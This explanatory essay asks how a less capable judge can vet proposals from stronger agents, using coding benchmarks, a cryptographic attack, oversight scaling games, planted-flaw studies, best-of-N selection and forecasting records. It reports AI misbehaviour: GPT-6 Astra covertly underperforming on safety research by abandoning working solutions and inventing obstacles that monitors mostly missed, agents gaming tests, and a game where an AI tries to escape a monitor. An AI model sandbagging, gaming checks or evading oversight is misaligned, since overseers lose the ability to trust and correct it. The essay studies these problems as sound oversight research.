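In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave an AI agent 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but when people reviewed it, none of it was ready to merge as it was. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and low code quality. The tests could not detect most of these faults because nobody had designed them to do so. The agent used a model from early 2025, and newer models write much better code, so the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge may be smaller now.

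FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, is meant to measure what the tests leave out. It grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In a comparison that Anthropic published the next month, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%. This shows that producing acceptable code remains much harder than the best scores on older benchmarks suggest. It does not show how many of the rejected changes would have passed ordinary tests, which is what METR measured.

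Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from open-source projects, was for a time a standard way to compare coding models. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflated their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A test might do this by requiring a function name that the problem never mentioned.

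*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, argues that such problems have reversed the old intuition that verifying a solution is easier than generating one. Agents can now easily generate complicated solutions, but reliably verifying them has become harder. The paper gives two reasons. People never fully specify their intentions, so every test only approximates what they want. Training an AI system on a test also makes it better at passing in ways nobody intended, which widens the gap between what the test measures and what people want.

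The paper compares the work left for people once a machine does the writing, which is the comparison that matters for a veto holder. It doesn't show that verifying a program takes more work than writing it would take the same person. The second reason applies less to a veto holder who makes a few decisions and keeps the criteria private, but a proposer who sees which plans get through can still learn to please the veto holder.

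The paper also reports that better-designed checks can suppress much of this behaviour, but concludes that no fixed check will keep working as the systems improve. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors adds that every exploit reveals part of what people wanted but had never put into words. A developer can then add a test for it. This is a sensible way to improve software, but some bad proposals have to get through, or nearly get through, before the check can catch others like them.

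### HAWK and the claim that no attack exists

The buyer of a lock or a cipher wants to know that nobody can break it. No test suite can show this, because it would have to cover every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of yet.

HAWK was a method for signing digital documents, designed so that nobody could forge a signature, even with a quantum computer. It was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on it that Claude Mythos Preview had found with one researcher. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

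The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving 128-bit strength, for example, would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

The reviewers had failed for two years to find a successful attack with the methods and time they had, but this was much weaker evidence that a stronger searcher would also fail. The refuted exponential-time hypothesis had rested on the same kind of evidence. If a committee had approved HAWK in June 2026, it would have accepted a flawed design despite following a careful process.

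The case also supports Christiano's view that flaws are easy to confirm once somebody points them out. The designers recognised the attack within a day, although they were experts and would have had good reason to look for a mistake in it. They could confirm it without waiting for someone to forge a signature in practice. Because HAWK was not yet in use, withdrawing it was far easier than replacing it in millions of devices would have been.

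Standards bodies can ask the strongest available AI systems to attack a design before approving it. That would have caught HAWK's weakness. But surviving such an attack would not prove that the next design is safe, because a stronger system might find a weakness a year later.

### Checks that anyone can run again

Proofs, tests and attacks on ciphers help a weak veto holder because the standard stays fixed during the check (as with objective truth in Wei's list), the result is available almost immediately, and anyone who doubts it can repeat the check. When dozens of people compile the same proof and independent programs accept it, a veto holder does not have to trust the proposer or any single expert.

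A specification gap is also much easier to repair when the check can be repeated. The fix for the wrong constant in libcrux changes one short expression, and CE Labs can then rerun the proof. Axiom could replace Walter's faulty argument and then check everything that depended on it. But a legislature that discovers 15 years into a pension reform that it chose the wrong criterion cannot rerun those years.

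Code review already has some of this difficulty. Two maintainers may disagree about whether a change is good enough, and confusing code may cause no trouble until somebody has to modify it a year later. By then other parts of the program may depend on it, and the person who approved it may have left.

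## How often weaker judges catch flawed proposals

Most plans can't be checked mechanically line by line, so a person or an AI system has to read and judge them. Researchers can measure how accurate these judgments are if they already know which proposals are bad, for example because they planted the flaws themselves. Most of the judges in recent experiments are AI models, which researchers can test cheaply on thousands of proposals. The results still matter to a human veto holder, because Christiano and Leike both expect people to rely on critics when judging work they could not have produced, and Leike wants many of those critics to be AI systems.

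### Judges who know less than their advisers

In a consultancy experiment, a single adviser argues for one answer to a question, and a judge who knows less can question the adviser before deciding. Half the time, the experimenters make the adviser defend the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues introduced this set-up in 2023 as a baseline for debate, and Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues ran similar comparisons in 2024. Some judges were people and others were AI models. According to Zhang and colleagues, who review this work, judges were less accurate with a single adviser than with two debaters arguing for opposite answers. When people questioned a single adviser, many of their mistakes came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

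A veto holder who hears only from the proposer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, so these experiments support asking a second expert to argue against the proposal. But one of the two debaters always defended the right answer, whereas a minister's two advisers may both be wrong.

Other kinds of help can backfire. Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people checked facts using explanations from a language model. They worked more efficiently but accepted answers that were convincingly wrong. Saunders and colleagues (2020) showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied so widely that the combined verdict was unreliable. This is a problem for the hope that a debate can reduce a long argument to one step that anybody can judge.

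A larger gap in ability makes the judge's task harder. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models play four games in which a "guard" tries to stop or expose an opponent:

- In Mafia, a group of villagers has to work out which player is secretly eliminating the others.
- In Debate, a judge has to pick the right side after reading the arguments.
- In Backdoor Code, an auditor has to spot a hidden fault that another model has put into a program.
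- In Wargames, a monitor has to keep an AI system from escaping from a fictional company, while a third model narrates what happens.

They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win about 91% of games. When the opponent's general ability was 400 points above the guard's, the estimated chance that oversight would succeed was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These estimates assume the guard can work through a chain of intermediate models, like the one Clymer proposed, with the best number of links. The chances fall further as the gap widens.

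Debate has the highest of the four figures, but a judge who tossed a coin would also pick the right side half the time. The other three figures are hard to compare because evenly matched players do not have equal chances in every game. All the players were AI models, so the figures do not measure how well a person would do against a system that much more capable.

### Experiments with one planted flaw

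A plan is harder to judge than an answer, because it may fail in a way that only its results would reveal. To test judgments of plans, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, built 1,858 pairs of designs for machine learning experiments. The experiments came from papers that leading conferences had selected for special presentation. AI models wrote up each experiment as a proposal of about 1,050 words, then made a second version with one flaw, typically by changing about 20 words. In a flawed version, a new method might get more tuning than its competitor, so that the new method could win without being better.

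The judge, again an AI model, has to pick the sounder version. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it is right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5, one of the two best models, scored 77.9%.

A veto holder usually sees one plan, without a sound version to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues tested this too, on 1,000 of the pairs, by having the models score each proposal separately from 0 to 100. Every model did worse than when comparing the two versions side by side. Opus 5 was still the best, but it scored the sound version higher in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

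We can use this to estimate roughly how well such a judge would use a veto. Suppose the judge approves every plan above a fixed score, and the scores of sound and flawed plans follow two bell curves of the same width. A sound plan will outscore a flawed one 68.8% of the time if the centres of the curves are about 0.69 standard deviations apart. If the judge sets the passing score low enough to approve 90% of sound plans, it will catch only about 28% of flawed ones. To catch 80% of flawed plans, it would have to reject about 56% of sound ones.

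The models might do better on ordinary flaws, because Ebadian and colleagues left out pairs that some models found easy. But the two plans in each pair were nearly identical, while the proposals a veto holder reviews will also differ in subject, style and ambition, which makes it harder to apply one standard to them all.

The models often noticed the planted problem and then explained it away. They accepted it as common practice in the field, repeated the plan's justification for it, or took extra detail as a sign of rigour. One model acknowledged that the flawed design leaked information through its captions, but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. A proposer who wants approval can easily supply detail, openness and a plausible justification.

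On 896 hard pairs of designs, the models did better when told that one of the two designs contained a flaw, and better still when told what type of flaw to look for. This supports Christiano's view that a judge who knows what to look for can find much more, but it also supports Wentworth's side of their dispute, because in this experiment someone who already knew the answer had to provide the hint.

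People with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample of 210 pairs, each containing an original experiment design and a version edited to add a flaw. They first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and decided whether it was real. From their verdicts, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs contain a real and important flaw. In most of the other cases, the reviewers agreed that the edit had changed the method but not that it had made the experiment clearly worse. So experts may regard even a deliberately planted flaw as a reasonable choice. The reviewers knew that each pair contained a tampered design, so the study does not show how often people find such flaws unaided.

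A judge's instructions can matter as much as its ability. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, on research proposals that experts had rated. With a standard prompt, the model passed every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% but also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. If 20% of proposals were unsound (an invented figure), the more aggressive prompt would reduce the share of approved proposals that are unsound only from 19% to 13%.

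### Faulty laws and weak work

Lawmakers approve texts in which a small change can have large effects. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) asked volunteer lawyers to alter existing laws so that each change looked harmless but caused a serious legal problem. Six AI models received both the original and the altered text and had to find the problem. The best, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it 10% of the time (±13.5 percentage points). The others did so between 1.9% and 6.7% of the time.

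All six models were from mid-2025, and newer ones may do much better. The lawyers had also cut the laws down to the relevant sections, which probably made the problems easier to find than in a complete act. Sadler and Sherburn expected legal experts to do much better than the models but did not test any, so the study does not show whether a parliament's own lawyers would have caught the changes.

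There is a little evidence on how well people catch sabotage in research code. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* summarises a test on 11 sabotaged AI safety projects. The best AI auditor ranked a sabotaged project as more suspicious than a clean one about 77% of the time, and people with AI help did slightly worse.

Work can also be bad without containing a specific flaw that a reviewer could point to. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The model abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles. According to SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), the model completed 40% fewer tasks when they were described as safety research than when they were described as research to make AI more capable.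 OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the underperformance.

OpenAI could measure the difference because it had many similar tasks and could change the description. A veto holder who gets one disappointing plan cannot make that comparison and would probably conclude that the problem was hard.

### Experts who disagree about which plan is better

For many plans, nobody can say with certainty which is better, so researchers compare a judge's opinion with experts' opinions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

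Baig and colleagues then checked how often researchers from the other discussion pair shared one researcher's preference between two proposals. Before discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, which is about chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, but only for judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference on 77% of these pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60%, more than any other model they tried. It was the only model to score higher than guessing could easily explain, and the margin was narrow. Opus 5, which had found many of the planted flaws in *Tampered ML*, scored close to chance.

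A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal, and the reader thought the models had used little reasoning and no web search. The objection is fair, and some disagreements came from simple misreadings that more time would probably fix. But the researchers also disagreed about whether particular techniques would work, and another hour of reading might not have settled that.

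Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, since ten researchers from the same small field may share a mistake. For a veto holder, the low agreement before discussion is more worrying. If two qualified reviewers would often reach opposite verdicts on the same plan, the decision depends heavily on which one the veto holder happens to ask.

AI reviewers may also favour proposals that an AI system has written. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) collected 32 one-page research plans. For each of eight projects, a specialist wrote one plan and three AI models wrote one each. Four human and two AI reviewers scored the plans without being told who had written each one.

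| Reviewer | Average for human plans | Average for AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four people | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Nobody carried out the plans, so the AI reviewers could in principle be right. But if a minister asks an AI assistant to check another AI system's plan, part of the assistant's approval may be a preference for how AI systems write. Both AI reviewers also correctly identified whether a human or an AI wrote each plan. The human reviewers did so for 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones.

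In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with papers researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. They rated the AI proposals closest to the human work on presentation and furthest below it on likelihood of success. A judge who relies on presentation would therefore overrate the AI proposals.

Judges' opinions of a proposal matter less when it can be tested quickly. Anthropic built AI agents that work on one alignment failure at a time in another AI model. An agent proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes, and uses the model's scores on safety benchmarks to improve the method over many rounds. Fixes are judged by these scores, so nobody has to evaluate the proposal by reading it. With a pension reform, someone has to make the decision before there are any such scores.

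### Redrafting a rejected plan

Error rates for a single review can make a veto look safer than it is, because a proposer may be able to try again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of proposals are harmful, and the judge catches 80% of those and passes 90% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 200 are harmful and 40 of these get through, along with 720 of the 800 sound ones. Harmful proposals then make up about 5% of the 760 approvals, compared with 20% without the veto, so this judge is very useful.

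Now suppose the proposer can redraft a rejected plan up to four times. Each redraft changes the presentation but leaves the harm in place, and the judge's errors are independent across reviews. A harmful plan fails all five reviews with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it passes one 67% of the time. Nearly every sound plan also eventually passes. Harmful plans now make up 14% of approvals, even though the judge's accuracy on each review hasn't changed.

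| Reviews allowed | Harmful plans that pass | Sound plans that pass | Harmful share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 67% | almost 100% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 89% | almost 100% | 18.2% |

With enough attempts everything passes, and the harmful share returns to the original 20%. The veto then only delays bad plans.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the judge's errors are independent. A judge who remembers why the last version failed can insist that the proposer address that objection first. If the harm is still there, the judge will probably catch it again, so redrafting gains the proposer little. The proposer may also respond to a refusal by removing the harm, which is the main reason to allow redrafts. But detailed objections also show a dishonest proposer where the judge looks.

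A second reviewer can also help. If two reviewers with these error rates must both approve a draft and their errors are independent, the harmful share after five attempts is only 4.4%. But two officials with the same training will often miss the same flaw, as will two copies of the same AI model.

### Submitting the most convincing draft

A proposer who can predict the judge's verdict can write 100 drafts and submit only the one the judge will like best, without having any rejected first. If the judge relies on an AI model that anyone can use, the proposer can have the same model score every draft. The judge sees one impressive plan and doesn't know about the other 99.

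Computer scientists call this best-of-N selection, where N is the number of drafts. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out what happens under simple assumptions. Let P be the judge's score for a draft and G its true quality, both measured in standard deviations from the average draft. Suppose both follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ. We can then write

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²)·Z,

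where Z covers everything about the draft's quality that the judge's score does not reflect. The proposer picks the draft with the highest P. Since Z is independent of P, this choice does nothing to improve Z, which is zero on average. The expected quality of the chosen draft is therefore ρ times its expected score. For a judge with ρ = 0.5, this gives:

| Drafts | Judge's score for the chosen draft | Its true quality |
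|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Selection improves the plan in this model, but only half as much as the judge's score suggests. The difference between the score and the true quality grows with the number of drafts. A judge who knew that ρ was 0.5 could correct for this by halving every score. Few judges know how closely their scores correlate with true quality, and they would have trouble finding out for policy proposals.

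Making up for imperfect judgment also takes many more drafts. A perfect judge needs ten drafts to find one that is 1.54 standard deviations better than average, while a judge whose scores correlate with true quality at ρ = 0.5 needs nearly 600.

Without these assumptions, more drafts can make the result worse. Reddy M and Karmakar also ran a simulation in which the drafts were short computer programs built from operations such as "add 1" and "multiply by 3". A program's true score was the share of eight test cases it got right. One check ran the program. The other was trained on 1,000 examples and used only surface features, such as the program's length and which operations followed one another.

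A program chosen at random scored 0.079 on average. When the simulation chose the best of 2,048 programs by running them, the score rose to 0.831. When it chose by surface features, the true score peaked with about 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 with 2,048, while the scores from the surface check kept rising. With so many candidates, the search had found programs that scored well on the surface check for reasons unrelated to what they did.

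True quality does not always fall. In a larger simulation, it levelled off. Correlation can also be misleading. In tests on real programming problems, some AI judges whose scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the truth still achieved 74% of what a perfect check would have with 32 candidates, because they were fairly good at picking out the best ones. The formula is more useful for understanding the effect than for predicting its size.

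In the same tests, an AI model instructed to fool the judge failed to raise its scores, but picking the highest-scoring answers from a batch of honest ones produced large overestimates. A proposer can therefore mislead a judge without intending to. For example, a ministry might draft 50 honest versions of a reform and send the cabinet the one that did best with a test audience. The winner is likely to be one whose weaknesses the audience failed to notice.

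### Why the error rates may not carry over to policy

The share of approved proposals that are harmful depends on the share that were harmful when submitted. In *Tampered ML*, the researchers made exactly half of the designs tampered versions. The judge in the redrafting example catches 80% of harmful plans and passes 90% of sound ones. If half of all proposals were harmful, 18% of the plans this judge approved would be harmful. If only 1% were harmful, the figure would be 0.2%. Nobody knows what proportion of policies from a very capable AI system would be harmful, or whether that proportion would stay the same from year to year.

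Planted flaws are also limited to those somebody already knew how to create. A reviewer might catch 80% of them and still miss every example of a problem the field has not discovered yet, like the attack on HAWK. Ebadian and colleagues consider even their own figures optimistic, since a real proposal may have several interacting weaknesses and no sound version to compare it with. They add that reading cannot settle some design choices, and that researchers may have to try both designs and compare the results. A government choosing between two pension systems can rarely try both on the same population.

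Researchers can leave out cases on which experts disagree too much to provide a reliable answer. Baig and colleagues, for example, improved their test by keeping only pairs on which somebody was confident and saw a large difference. But a legislature cannot postpone every contested reform until its experts agree. Some disagreements are also about whose interests matter more, which no answer key could resolve.

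Policy judges have some advantages over the judges in these experiments. They may have months instead of ten minutes, a staff to check details, and opponents of the plan who gain from exposing a weakness. The experiments with single advisers and opposed debaters suggest that such opponents may help a good deal. Nobody has measured how much these advantages help a real legislature refuse bad plans.

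A legislature could test its reviewers by slipping draft bills with known faults into their work. This would show how often they catch clumsy definitions, missing safeguards or wrong sums, and whether a new AI assistant helps. Measuring how often bills with no known fault go on to do harm would require a different study, in which somebody follows approved bills for years and works out which later changes they caused.

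## What predictions and track records can tell a non-expert

A veto holder who cannot judge a plan may still be able to judge the person who proposes it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. A minister has this problem when one economist says a pension reform will raise employment and another says the reform will lower it. The minister has no reliable opinion of their own and no time to become an economist.

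Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments that the two experts give, and how well each answers the other
2. whether further experts agree with one of them
3. what people qualified to assess experts think of each, including the degrees and other credentials they have awarded
4. each expert's interests and biases
5. each expert's track record

Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to use because they contain many steps that only an expert can check. A novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not, which Goldman counts as some evidence of greater knowledge. But a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

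Counting experts works only if they form their opinions at least partly independently. If a guru's 1,000 followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence, because they would also agree with the guru's mistakes. A second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right. For example, if the second expert agrees 80% of the time when the first is right and 40% of the time when the first is wrong, their agreement doubles the odds that the first is right.

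Credentials help, but a non-expert then has to judge whether the people who award them are reliable. Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Knowing the experts' interests helps less when both have something to gain.

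### Statements that anyone can check later

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes judge an expert's past answers even when they cannot judge the present ones, because they can check some statements later that they could not check when they were made. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner who cannot say which repair it needs can still feel whether the room gets cooler afterwards.

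Some of these successes are also hard to attribute to luck, as when a doctor picks a medicine that works from tens of thousands. Once novices have identified a few real experts, they can place some trust in the people those experts train or recommend. This method doesn't help with cognitive islands, where no outsider can see any results, and Goldman admits that it often fails elsewhere too. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the court to investigate the past successes of two expert witnesses.

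### Experts who gain from being believed

Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, considers experts whose interests differ from those of the people they advise, such as a politician who wants votes or a mechanic who wants work. A track record of success shows that such experts can find the right answer, but they may still give a wrong one when that serves their interests. Guerrero therefore thinks we also need a record of their integrity, showing for example whether they have faked data, quoted selectively or kept repeating claims without answering the people who refuted them. Often these records don't exist, or only other experts can understand them.

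A veto holder can sometimes make the adviser share the risk. Guerrero gives the example of officials who oversaw a Chinese airline's preparations for the millennium bug and were in the air on one of its planes as the year 2000 began. This worked because anyone could see at midnight whether the preparations had succeeded. But rewards tied to a poor measure can make things worse, as when executives whose pay depends on the share price commit fraud to raise it.

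Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that applying Goldman's criteria already takes expertise. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the new ones work, you know the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether you needed new ones. Asking your friends how often they replace theirs won't tell you, because they may drive differently. Policy records are even harder to judge. Economists and epidemiologists disagree about which effects of the COVID-19 lockdowns to count, and researchers have not even settled how the 2008 recession affected death rates. Levy concludes that people mostly use the criteria to extend trust they already have, for instance from a university to its professors.

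Levy grants that some track records are easy to read, but says people will already have used those records to settle the dispute. That is a good objection to relying on track records in an old public dispute, but a weaker one when the veto holder can create a new record. A minister can ask both economists to predict next year's employment, after they agree on which figures count. Levy also concedes that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, since the person choosing can build on whatever the experts agree about. But the brake-pad problem remains, because a minister who asks only for predictions that are easy to check may learn nothing about whether the country needs the reform.

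### How to score a probability forecast

Advisers are rarely certain, so it is more informative to ask them for probabilities. The most common way to mark these is the Brier score,

(f − x)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

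Suppose two advisers forecast the same four events:

| Event | Happened? | Adviser A | A's score | Adviser B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty signed by June | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| Inflation above 3% | yes | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0 |
| Early election | no | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0 |
| Ceasefire holds | no | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.145 | | 0.25 |

Both advisers were on the right side of 50% in three of their four predictions. A scored better because A was less sure about the ceasefire.

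The Brier score also rewards honesty. If you believe an event is 70% likely, saying so gives you an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 50% would give you an expected score of 0.25, and saying 100% would give you 0.30.

But scores depend on how hard the questions are. An adviser who predicts only that quiet borders will stay quiet will score very well. To compare two advisers fairly, the veto holder has to ask both the same questions and not let either choose the questions.

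### How long a record has to be

A good record may be due to luck. If 1,000 advisers answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about one of them will get all ten right. A non-expert therefore needs to know how many predictions it takes to tell a better adviser from a lucky one.

Suppose ordinary advisers are right 60% of the time, and we want to know whether a new one is right 70% of the time. We accept a 5% risk of mistaking an ordinary adviser for a better one, and want an 80% chance of recognising a better one. Those two conditions correspond to 1.645 and 0.84 standard deviations on a bell curve, so the number of predictions we need is about

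n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 142.

With 140 predictions, an ordinary adviser gets 84 right on average and a better one gets 98. If we set the pass mark at 94, about 5% of ordinary advisers pass by luck and about 80% of the better ones pass. If we don't know either adviser's true accuracy, comparing the two takes about 280 predictions from each.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, gives a similar figure from practical experience. It says that telling consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes on the order of 100 different questions. The project was a large forecasting tournament that identified "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records, and its participants needed nine months to build those records.

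Few governments make 100 decisions about wars, major treaties or constitutional changes in a decade. The United States has amended its constitution only 27 times since 1789. If a government makes one such decision a year, and its adviser makes one prediction about each, a record of 140 predictions will take 140 years. With only ten predictions, we would have to set the pass mark at nine correct to keep the risk of passing an ordinary adviser below 5%, and a better adviser would then pass only 15% of the time.

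The adviser could make several predictions about each decision, but these would not be independent. Someone who misjudges a rival government's intentions will probably be wrong about the inspections, the troop movements and the next summit. If the adviser makes ten predictions about each of 14 treaties, and the errors within each treaty have a correlation of 0.5, the 140 predictions provide only as much evidence as about 25 independent ones (140/(1 + 9 × 0.5)).

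Large differences in accuracy show up much sooner. Fourteen independent predictions, with a pass mark of 12 correct, are enough to tell an adviser who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. A short record can therefore show that an adviser is very bad or outstanding, but it cannot rank two competent ones.

AI forecasters can build long track records faster because they can answer thousands of questions at once. In October 2025, superforecasters still scored better than the best language models on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about future events. A straight-line projection at the time put the models level with them around the end of 2026. Models have improved a great deal since, so we can't infer from the 2025 result who is ahead now. A developer may also replace a model within months, before anyone can check its ten-year forecasts, and the new model may not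 have the same strengths.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

People have made long-range forecasts for decades, but few are useful as a track record. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, many are too vague to score, the information needed to check the others can be hard to find, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) used better data in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters gave probabilities for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. By 2022, all of these forecasts could be scored.

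On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for well-educated people from other fields (lower is better). When specialists gave a country a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others, and their better score didn't come from raising more alarms. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092), and everyone's errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

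Some people can forecast some political events decades ahead, and expertise can help, but the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period. Tetlock and his co-authors also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. A minister could not have known in 1997 that the nuclear specialists deserved extra trust on their subject and the border specialists did not.

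### Scoring forecasters against each other

Some questions resolve too late to be useful, or never resolve. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a method for these. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into two teams that cannot communicate, and pays each forecaster based on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If you expect the other team to work hard and report what it finds, your best strategy is to do the same.

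Karger and colleagues first tried a version of this on questions whose answers would soon be known. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, a second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that the organisers would award its prizes at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On another measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

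This is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy, so the second group's target was tied to real outcomes. When a question never resolves, neither team is tied to real outcomes in this way.

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predict how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly (a correlation of 0.83). They expected a strict three-week stay-at-home order to save more lives in 2020 than any other single policy, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save the fewest. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning only large gatherings, but several studies found little evidence that stay-at-home orders worked better than other measures. Karger and colleagues suggest that those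 studies may have covered less strict orders.

The forecasters also badly underestimated total deaths, and the high correlation between the teams did not reveal this error. Their median forecast without any of the policies was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

The method's main weakness is that two teams that share a mistake will predict each other very well. Teams can also settle on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can win by all giving a careful estimate of 500 million, the 100 million suggested by a quick search, or simply zero. If everyone knows that at least one of them always works hard, the others have to work hard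 too, but the organiser has to find such a person and convince the others that this person always works hard.

A forecaster with rare information also has a reason to ignore it, because the other team may not have it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that are hard to find, but not with a flaw that nobody in the field has thought of, which a veto holder may worry about most. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 exercise, seven of the 19 forecasters who answered said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the difference was usually small.

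### From frequent small questions to rare large ones

Nobody can build a long record of forecasting wars, so a veto holder might test advisers on elections, prices and troop movements, then trust the best of them about a war. The nuclear forecasts give this idea some support, because the specialists who did better over five years also did better over 25, while the border specialists had no advantage over either period. But each comparison covers only one subject, so neither shows that a good forecaster of elections can predict how a war will end.

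Track records are also less useful for judging predictions of rare disasters. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each year. One adviser correctly says 1% every year, and another says 0%. There is a 61% chance that 50 years pass without the event, in which case the adviser who said 0% will have a perfect score. Even in the long run, their expected Brier scores are nearly identical, at 0.0099 and 0.0100.

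Tetlock and his co-authors recommend logarithmic scoring for such risks. The penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability the adviser gave to what happened. An adviser who gave 1% to a disaster that then occurs gets a penalty of 4.6, and one who gave it 0% gets an infinite penalty. This gives advisers a strong reason not to dismiss the risk, but the veto holder finds out who dismissed it only after the disaster.

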